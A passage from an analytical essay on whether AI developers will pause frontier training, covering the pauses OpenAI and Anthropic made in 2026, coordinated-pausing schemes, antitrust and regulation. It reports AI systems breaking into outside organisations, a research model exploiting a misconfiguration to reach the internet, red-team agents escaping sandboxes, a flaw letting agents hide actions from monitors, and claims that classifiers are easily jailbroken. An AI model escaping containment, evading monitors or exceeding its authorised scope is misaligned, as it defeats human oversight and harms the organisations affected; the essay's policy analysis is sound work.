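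A delay therefore remains possible when Anthropic is well ahead. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). By Amodei's account of the race, it will rarely have such a lead. Some protections, including the Level 3 measures against chemical and biological weapons, do not depend on competitors, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep those in place.

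Anthropic replaced the duty to stop with duties to explain itself. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it decides to continue partly because its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Karnofsky adds that a company proceeding with high-risk systems would have to explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

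It is hard to know how much this lowered q. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather it admit this than keep a promise it would not follow. But they expect the change to make the deployment of dangerous models more likely, because breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. When Karnofsky first promoted these policies, he likewise thought they would work because companies would be embarrassed to miss a standard they had announced. He credits this pressure with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons. A pledge that can be amended may still raise q somewhat, by making it more embarrassing not to pause.

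Anthropic changed its policy as it was becoming clear what keeping the old one would require. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much alone.

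He argues that the company learned from its mistakes, which is partly convincing. Tests turned out to be less informative about danger than he had expected in 2023, and politicians were less willing to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. But he also writes that he already thought security against states was unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. A unilateral pause was never among his main aims. So his aims have changed little, but anyone who took Anthropic's 2023 footnote literally has seen the company give up a rule because it was about to become expensive to follow.

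Karnofsky went on to say he did not believe that any frontier company "will actually unilaterally pause or slow AI development (by a significant amount)" because of such a policy. He allowed that a unilateral pause to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and politics at the time.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months, companies were pausing. The first case that year was a delayed release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

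The halts in training came after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks. The company announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Earlier that month, it had also stopped internal work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. It said at the time that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Stopping that work was the closest any company came in 2026 to a conditional pause, because OpenAI did so partly in response to a danger level it had defined beforehand.

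A few days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, Anthropic disclosed a similar pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after finding that its systems had broken into three organisations, and stopped training them in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some of the high-risk environments remained off. Fortune (2026) quoted one commenter who asked Anthropic to act "proactively" next time, before a loss of control.

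OpenAI's widest pause began on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It covered training, evaluation and internal use of the company's most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, and some agents reached the internet. The company fixed the problems they found and tightened its network restrictions before restarting.

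OpenAI alone judged that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public learned on 23 October that training had restarted 22 days earlier, after a pause half that long.

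On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the release had been planned for October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It would delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, and by longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly people working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, into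 safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Separately, Anthropic is holding back general releases until it is better at detecting misuse.

| Case | Trigger | Length | What continued | Cost | Did an earlier rule require it? |
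|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some reinforcement learning, its largest planned run and some work on Astra | July break-in at Hugging Face; possible "critical" cyber level | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; the largest run restarted on 28 August | Other work on its models | Unknown | Perhaps in part, through the "critical" level |
| Anthropic, August: riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks; some environments stayed off longer | Lower-risk training | Unknown | None known |
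| OpenAI, September: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Work on less capable models | A competitive cost, by its own account; no figure | None known |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | Sale of existing models | The planned October release | None known |
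| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | None; a higher standard | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sale of existing models | Six weeks or more in a close race | No; it set the standard at the time |
| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | Inadequate detection of misuse | Until detection improves | Sale of existing models | Unknown | None known |

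Karnofsky's forecast has held up, but only because of its qualifications. He said that no company would pause significantly because of a scaling policy, and as far as outsiders can tell, only OpenAI's caution over Astra owed much to one. But companies did pause unilaterally, which someone who remembered only the gist of the forecast would not have expected. Whether the pauses were "significant" is a matter of opinion. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and he has some support from METR's finding, reported by WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

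The developers who paused in August and September 2026 didn't have to argue about what a test result implied, because their systems had already broken into real computers. The break-ins provided evidence that capability tests had not, but only after the damage had begun. A plan to pause before the first serious harm can't rely on such evidence.

Anthropic's November delay is the only halt in training that clearly came before an incident, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a batch of models and would spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Staff who knew that the delay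 was fake would also have a strong reason to say so.

Competitors did not wait for either company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's widest halt and ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. A rival's pause was not enough to make Anthropic or Google stop, though both had probably been preparing these releases since long before, so the timing doesn't show that either company exploited a pause.

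Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its September halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within the same few months without a public agreement, and each one's delay reduced the competitive disadvantage of the other's. RogerDearnaley suggests that this helps to explain Anthropic's decision, together with a growing lead over Chinese developers, who could learn less easily from the two companies' models' outputs because of steps both had taken.

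### Short pauses and long ones

The evidence supports a fairly high q for a short voluntary pause by OpenAI or Anthropic after a visible failure. Both stopped some training after finding out what their systems had done, and OpenAI did so twice. But this evidence is biased, because companies announce their pauses and have little reason to disclose warnings they didn't act on. According to KTVU, Google's models broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Nobody outside the industry can count the warnings that led to no pause, and the behaviour of two companies is weak evidence about Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

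There is no track record for long pauses. The longest halt in training planned in 2026 was about six weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought the old policy might have demanded years. People's statements suggest that q is low. Karnofsky thought it would be wrong for Anthropic to slow down that much alone, and Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. Amodei did promise to stop if safety proved impossible, but the blogger thezvi found no explanation in the essay of how he would discover this or why he would then stop.

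Anthropic's measures for future models are also brief. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capability, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step, and wants Congress to require much longer waits.

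The evidence fits probabilities of about 80 per cent for a short pause at these two companies and 10 per cent for a unilateral halt of a year or more, though it is too thin to rule out quite different figures. In the worked example, waiting was better than stopping only if q was above one third. If a few weeks of work would fix a share s of the hard cases, a developer's overall q is 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s). On these figures, waiting is better only if short pauses would be enough in more than a third of the cases where alignment proves hard.

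The dangers that conditional pause plans exist for would probably be harder to fix than OpenAI's September problem, which was mostly faulty software and settings that its engineers could find and repair in 11 days. They look more like Karnofsky's remaining worries. Some of the risks of AI seeking power may not appear until systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand, and much of the research is so exploratory that nobody can say whether it will succeed. On security against the best-equipped states, he quotes the research organisation RAND's judgment that the highest level is "currently not possible". The lower figure is therefore more relevant.

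An AI incident that did great and undeniable damage could change that, because a company's directors, shareholders and rivals might all come to want a long halt at the same time. Planners who count on this are relying on the harm coming early enough and being small enough to recover from. The incidents of 2026 were small enough to recover from, but the longest halt that followed any of them lasted weeks.

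### The American and Chinese governments

The governments best placed to order a general halt have shown no wish to. President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In late September he added that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen. Anthropic's November delay proved him partly wrong about companies, but no government has yet done the same.

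His account of the Chinese response is second-hand but similar. He attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping and quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants international coordination on safety while the United States keeps its export restrictions on advanced chips, and he has said that no slowdown should let China overtake, so China would in effect be agreeing to a slower race in which it stayed behind.

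Despite some hostility between the two governments, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also has an accord with AI companies that recommends outside evaluators like those Amodei proposed, and he welcomed both measures. These might help a later government decide that a pause was necessary, but they do not oblige anyone to stop. A plan that depends on a joint American and Chinese halt can work only if both governments abandon positions they took during the months when the companies were disclosing the break-ins.

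## Preparing now to make a later pause easier

The 10 per cent chance of a long halt reflects the laws, tests and contracts of late 2026, which planners can try to change. Pause readiness means having the tests, legal powers, verification methods and work plans that would make a later pause feasible and cheaper. Planners have to pay for this preparation now, whether or not a pause ever happens.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. In *The Capitalist's Conscience*, saanyaojha reads the essay as a request for a verifiable way for companies and countries to slow or temporarily pause AI development together. On this reading, by the time everyone agreed that AI was improving itself, the institutions needed to govern it would be obsolete. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared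 political institutions, for their slowness, to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a full day to say hello. Both points are reasons to start preparing for a pause early.

### What readiness has to achieve

In the worked example, waiting was worth 76 + 18q and stopping at once was worth 82. The 18 is the 30 per cent chance that alignment proves hard multiplied by the 60-point difference between pausing and not pausing. If preparing for a pause uses up 4 points and raises q by d, waiting is worth 76 + 18(q + d) − 4. Preparing is therefore better than waiting unprepared only if 18d is greater than 4, which means that d must be above about 0.22.

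This is a demanding test. A company whose q is already 0.8 cannot pass it, because q can rise by at most 0.2. A company whose q is below one third would otherwise stop today and get 82, so readiness has to beat 82, which requires raising q to about 0.56. Starting from 0.1, the figure for a long unilateral halt, d would have to be about 0.46. For a funder or regulator who cannot make the company stop today, the only alternative is waiting, so a d of 0.22 is enough.

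The test is easier to pass if the danger is more likely. With a 50 per cent chance that alignment proves hard, d only has to be above 0.13. Preparing may also improve the pause, since people who know what to do with the time will use it better. If a prepared pause were worth 90 instead of 80, a planner with a q of 0.5 would gain from any rise of more than about 0.12.

A long halt by several companies would seem to need six things: agreed tests, a way to check on rivals, antitrust permission, legal power to order a halt, other work for staff and computers, and pay that continues during the halt. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being in place, the chance of having all six would be about 26 per cent. A planner who builds only one of them may therefore raise q very little. OpenAI managed its 11-day halt with almost none of them, so they matter mainly for longer halts, which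 nobody has yet attempted.

### An early design for stopping together

*Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme of this kind. Each frontier model is tested for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. The developer contains the model and studies why it failed, and work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research papers. Because rivals would stop too, a developer would not have to fear falling behind them, which is the main reason not to stop alone.

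Alaga and Schuett set out four versions, which differ in who has power over the developers.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Whistle-blowers and the public | Each developer |
| Contract among developers | Financial penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | An agreement with the auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
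| Legal requirement | Law, with fines | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

They regarded the voluntary version as a stopgap and thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance of usefulness and feasibility. A contract seemed weaker to them because a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. A company with billions at stake may find that penalty acceptable. The pauses of 2026 were all voluntary, and none included the part of the scheme in which everyone else stops.

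### Tests that settle when to stop

Alaga and Schuett did not define the threshold that would trigger a pause. They wanted it high enough that such an intrusive measure would be rare but low enough to catch every dangerous model, and they thought the threshold for resuming should perhaps be higher still. They called the right balance an open question.

Three years later, the choice of capability thresholds is still open. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. Every policy METR studied the year before included capability thresholds, but the companies have not settled on a common set. Amodei's November proposal would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but it gives no values for those thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para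 frenar la IA de frontera* notes. He would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In September, he also suggested a system of checkpoints. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes it, once a model reached a defined capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before the model could advance. This would help in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show that the risk is either low or high, because a developer without evidence would have to wait. The burden of proof would return to the developer, where Anthropic's 2023 policy had put it.

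Such a rule still needs tests that work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams (2026). Capable models may also evade assessments. Developers, evaluators and CAISI could probably agree within months on a crude trigger, such as an agent breaking into outside computers, but by then harm would have begun. A test that gives earlier warning depends on research, and nobody can predict when that research will succeed.

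### Checking that rivals have stopped

A company will pause for longer if it can see that its rivals have paused too. Within the United States, the main proposal is embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step in verifying any commitment about pace. They would report incidents and examine both how a company trains its models and the finished products. Banks already have supervisors who work alongside their staff.

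Anthropic made the commitment on 12 September and agreed terms with METR in October, and by November METR had published findings about the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. So one company and one evaluator can set up this access in about two months. OpenAI promised the same access within a day of Anthropic. The access is narrower than promised, though, as thezvi reports that evaluators do not get everything an employee would because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

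Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* traces part of METR's funding to Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which raises the same doubt because the company is paying its own evaluator. These ties matter less for checking whether a training run is under way than for assessing whether a model is safe, which requires judgment. But a rival that distrusts METR may not accept its findings on either point, and the evaluator would do more for a joint pause if the competitors had a say in choosing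 it.

Embedded evaluators in California cannot observe a Chinese developer. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, so governments could look for a secret run by tracking the chips and data centres that house them. Researchers have proposed ways to locate chips already sold and bring them under monitoring. Only governments can require this, and it would probably take years because the chips are scattered across many owners and countries. Washington and Beijing have a hotline for reporting incidents, but it does not verify anything. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chips, including one called Chip Security, but his aim is to restrain China. A country that expects an inspection scheme to leave it worse off is unlikely to join.

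The most sceptical view of verification comes from antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, in a conversation that *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reproduces. antra argues that a state gains little everyday benefit from secret nuclear weapons, whereas AI is useful even to someone who hides it. antra also thinks that a huge amount of computing power is already untracked, that the threat of regulation would scatter it, and that research on new capabilities needs less of it than people assume. On this view, no rule on training could hold for more than three or four years. This is one person's guess in a chat, but even if it is right, a three-year halt would be longer than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

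### Permission to stop together

Companies that agree to pause AI development together may break the law. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court applying the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on cooperative research protects only part of what the companies would want to do. Directors would also have to consider their duties to shareholders.

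By 20 September, eight days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, under the Sherman Act for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

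Congress or the enforcement agencies would have to give permission, and neither seems inclined to. AI companies asked both for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver, but lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether even that would strengthen the largest firms (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

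Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that jointly slow down are restricting output, as a cartel does. It is less clear whether the companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors this in November, and one answer offered was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Alaga and Schuett imagined that separate agreements between each developer and a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they said they were not antitrust experts. An exemption that covered only halts triggered by an outside body would be harder to abuse than one that let rivals discuss their speed in general.

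A statute could avoid the antitrust issue. If the law orders every frontier developer to stop when a model fails a test, companies that obey have not made an agreement with one another. Legal power to order a stop would then largely remove the need for antitrust permission, at least inside one country.

### Giving the decision to someone else

When a government takes over the decision to pause, the company loses the option to continue, which it would later be tempted to use. This is precommitment as Strotz described it. A regulator loses no revenue in a halt, and its order applies to competitors at the same time. In September, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace, because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

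Anthropic's policy requests have changed over 2026. In June Amodei wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In the autumn somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model based on an independent evaluator's assessment, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that the bill would have let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm, and that it would have overridden certain state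 laws. Cimino replied that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some ideas, such as pacing, were too new to put into legal language.

Amodei's five principles of 30 November go much further, describing what a law on pacing might contain. According to Diario TI, the law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei had been using the vocabulary of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that his September essay links to.

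- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and not only at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
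- For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set the capability thresholds that models could not pass without matching safety.

Of the measures here, the waiting period comes closest to an automatic pause. It begins whenever a company has a much more capable model, so no one has to prove danger or find the courage to raise an alarm. Over the six generations Häggström assumed, it would add 360 to 540 days, compared with 84 under Anthropic's 14-day rule. But a company could use its previous model to improve its next one during that time. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

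Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and halt advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Under such a law, politicians would have to decide to let development continue, whereas under every company's plan they would have to decide to stop it. Neither this bill nor Amodei's principles had become law by the start of December. The White House had recommended outside evaluators in its voluntary accord with AI companies, but President Trump had rejected a slowdown.

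A later government can undo this sort of precommitment. Congress can repeal the law or underfund the agency, and a president can appoint officials who never use the power. Legislators may also weaken the power before the law passes by requiring proof of imminent catastrophe or a judge's consent. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a regulator whom everyone expects to give way has little influence from the start. Developers can also comply only on paper. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's AI safety law alongside its scaling policy, and suspects that a company that wanted to could give the regulator one account and keep another for itself.

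An agency may also come to serve the industry it regulates. According to Townhall, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. An AI regulator captured in this way might use its blocking power against newcomers and let the leading companies continue.

Two features would make a law harder to undo. The first is a default that applies without anyone's decision, like the waiting period, because an opponent would have to change the rule in public. The second is giving more than one authority the power to act. If a federal regulator and a state regulator would each independently order a justified halt with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one does so is 0.51. The actual gain would be smaller because both would be under similar pressures. It is still a reason to favour the federal floor that Amodei and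 thezvi both support, which leaves states free to do more, over a law that displaces state rules.

A treaty body would extend the precommitment to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interprets Anthropic's June essay as a call for multilateral arms control. But governments can cheat on treaties, and they usually keep a right to withdraw. antra says that national security officials think a treaty makes secret violations inconvenient without ending them. Partial compliance is useful in many fields, but antra thinks it fails for AI, where one covert programme may be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. No such treaty is in force, so nobody can yet test this argument in practice.

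### Staff, computers and pay

Employees can block a pause as effectively as shareholders. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* explains that a pause would stop the work of the people who make models more capable, and that they tend to have high status and long service. The dispute over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI showed them that staff can get their way by threatening to join a competitor en masse. If they leave a paused company, they take their skills to one that is still going, so the careful company falls behind and a less careful one gets closer to dangerous capabilities.

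The post recommends measures that any developer could take without outside help. A company could give staff early notice, perhaps through an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause, keep an up-to-date restructuring plan, and offer long paid leave to people who would rather not switch to other work. One commenter proposes that every employee have a "pause role", a project to join if a halt comes. Another expects less upheaval than the post does, because software companies reorganise all the time and the people who run servers or clean data would do much the same work for a different purpose. Anthropic's experience partly supports the second commenter. During its November delay it moved staff into security work within weeks and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But those people could expect model training to restart in January or soon after. It is less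 clear whether they would stay through a three-year pause, and a company could learn a little about that by rehearsing a pause before it needs one.

Alaga and Schuett, following earlier research, advised developers to decide beforehand which projects would use the computers a pause would leave idle, and to avoid promising release dates. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank, has a similar proposal for AI that automates AI research. If that automation crossed a set threshold, policy would encourage companies to shift computing power and staff into running existing models and building applications, or into making the automation safer and society more resilient. Running existing models brings in revenue, which would reduce what Karnofsky called business pain but, without some limit, would also pay for a larger training run afterwards.

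Pay is harder to fix. One commenter on the employee post noted that a share in future profits loses much of its value when the company stops, and advised paying people mainly in money. Another agreed and suggested buying back the shares already issued. Boards decide this, and could change the terms for new staff in a single pay round, though existing grants would take longer. For years this would have been expensive, because shares cost a company no cash and Anthropic was making losses, between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 by Townhall's figures. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November removes much of that obstacle. The listing has also made the problem more visible, because employees can now check each day what a delay has done to their savings. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price in the week before Amodei announced his delay.

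Researchers might also start a pause themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, proposes that employees sign a conditional pledge. If at least N people at each frontier developer signed, every signer would stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months, whether by taking leave, walking out or doing only safety work. A website would show how many people had signed at each organisation, without naming it, and would publish the signers' names only if the condition were met. The first step would be a survey to find values of N and K that people could accept.

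The condition removes the fear of stopping alone, and the pledge needs no board's approval. But the organiser would have to let signers withdraw, since some will change jobs, so each signer has their own q. The consequences for signers would also be very uneven. A researcher on an H-1B visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another US sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The proposer sees no risk-free way to verify where a signer works, and cannot lead the project. A commenter adds that the developers he trusts least are only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need signatures from xAI too. If AI takes over more of the research, a walkout by people will slow that research less.

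### Two objections

These preparations may never be used. The calculation already allows for this, since the planner spends 4 in every case and benefits only in the 30 per cent of cases where alignment proves hard. Anyone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should want d to exceed 0.67 before preparing, and is right to refuse most of the items above. However, much of the spending is useful even without a pause, because embedded evaluators and better tests can catch incidents in a company that never pauses. If these benefits recovered half the cost, the break-even value of d at a 30 per cent chance would fall to 0.11. Spare cash held for a halt and an antitrust exemption have less value without a pause.

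Preparations also go out of date. Amodei now says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world. Tests and work plans written for those models would have needed rewriting by 2026. If a planner has to pay 4 three times before the trigger comes, preparing is worthwhile only if d is above two thirds. It therefore makes sense to spend first on what lasts, such as legal powers, contracts and terms of pay, and to keep the tests and plans cheap enough to replace.

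The other objection is that a badly prepared pause may direct people to the wrong work. antra calls it "a pipe dream" to halt and use the time to discover a safe way forward, because anyone who wants power gains enormously by cheating, politicians find it almost impossible to end a halt, and AI systems that people treat as a threat may come to behave like one. Another participant in the conversation doubts that "alignment" is a good target if researchers take it to mean deference and harmlessness. antra generously supposes a 50 per cent chance that regulation after an incident would be good, and thinks bad regulation would do permanent damage.

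That estimate changes the calculation. If half of all pauses went well and were worth 80, and the other half were no better than carrying on, at 20, the average pause would be worth 50. Raising q by d would then be worth 9d instead of 18d, so d would have to exceed 0.44 for the preparation to be worthwhile. If a bad pause were worse than carrying on, as antra believes, d would have to be larger still.

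A former advocate of pausing, now warier of it, replies in the post that politicians are even more likely to botch a pause that has no plan behind it. antra answers that professional politicians would wreck the plan anyway. Both may be right, since a plan can improve the odds without making them good. Amodei does suggest how to use the time gained, but only by listing fields: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and better testing. A commenter on the employee post observes that the work worth doing depends on what caused the pause. A model that can help make pathogens calls for tighter security and access controls, while one that deceives its testers calls for interpretability research. A developer therefore needs a separate plan for each kind of alarm, with named staff and computing budgets.

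## Safety work that pays off without a pause

Developers and funders can also invest in pause-independent safety work, which reduces risk even if development never stops. A project qualifies if it would still make a catastrophe less likely while every frontier developer keeps training and releasing more capable models as fast as it can. A project may not qualify because it would take years and developers will not wait that long, or because only a company that had already slowed down could use the results.

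### Applying the test

An alignment method is useful without a pause if developers can apply it in training they would do anyway. After pretraining, developers adjust a model's behaviour in a stage called post-training, and adding a few thousand examples to that stage takes almost no extra time. A method that requires a new kind of model, or a mathematical proof that the model is safe, is useful only if researchers finish it before developers build dangerous models.

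Some information security work pays off without a pause. Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave its network, so that a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky calls this a pretty good bet in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and it works while training continues. But defending against the best-equipped states would require something close to a pause. Karnofsky also worries that Anthropic, by concentrating on the weights, neglected the many small repairs that would help against most kinds of attack.

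Misuse safeguards pay off without a pause because they run on models that are already on sale. The best-known are classifiers, filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Their effectiveness is disputed. A commenter under Karnofsky's post believes that anyone can jailbreak any current model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) with about ten hours of effort, which would be a small fraction of the time a weapons project takes. The commenter admits having thought about the question for only about five hours.

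Monitoring what staff and AI agents do inside a company is also useful without a pause, since it can catch a problem in a system that is already running. Incident reporting is too, because a developer that learns how a rival's agents escaped can look for the same fault in its own systems without stopping work. The benefit depends on how quickly companies disclose incidents, though, and Google took about four months to disclose the break-ins of May 2026.

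Some safety projects that might help a great deal, such as whole brain emulation, clearly would not pay off without a pause. Whole brain emulation would reproduce the workings of human brains in software, so that minds derived from people could check AI research at the speed of AI. The alignment plan summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes a guess, made with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with fairly powerful AI and up to trillions of dollars. A company a few months ahead of its rivals cannot wait that long.

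AI systems that do safety research are harder to classify. They are useful without a pause if they can find and fix problems at least as fast as other AI systems create them. The first good evidence on whether they can dates from August 2026.

### What shifting effort is worth

Suppose that the developer in the worked example moves some staff and computers from capabilities to pause-independent work. The move costs 4 points in every outcome, because the company earns less and loses part of its lead. In return, the worst outcome, in which alignment proves hard and nobody pauses, is worth 50 instead of 20 before that cost. The three outcomes are now worth 96, 76 and 46, so shifting effort is worth

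0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × (76q + 46(1 − q)) = 81 + 9q.

The shift is the best of the three choices when q is between one ninth and five ninths, or about 11 to 56 per cent. Below that range, stopping now is best, at 82, and above it, waiting without the shift is best, at 76 + 18q. At the 10 per cent estimated earlier for a long unilateral halt, the shift is worth 81.9, stopping 82 and waiting 77.8. A company that expects not to pause can therefore get almost as much from the shift as from stopping, if the figure of 50 is right.

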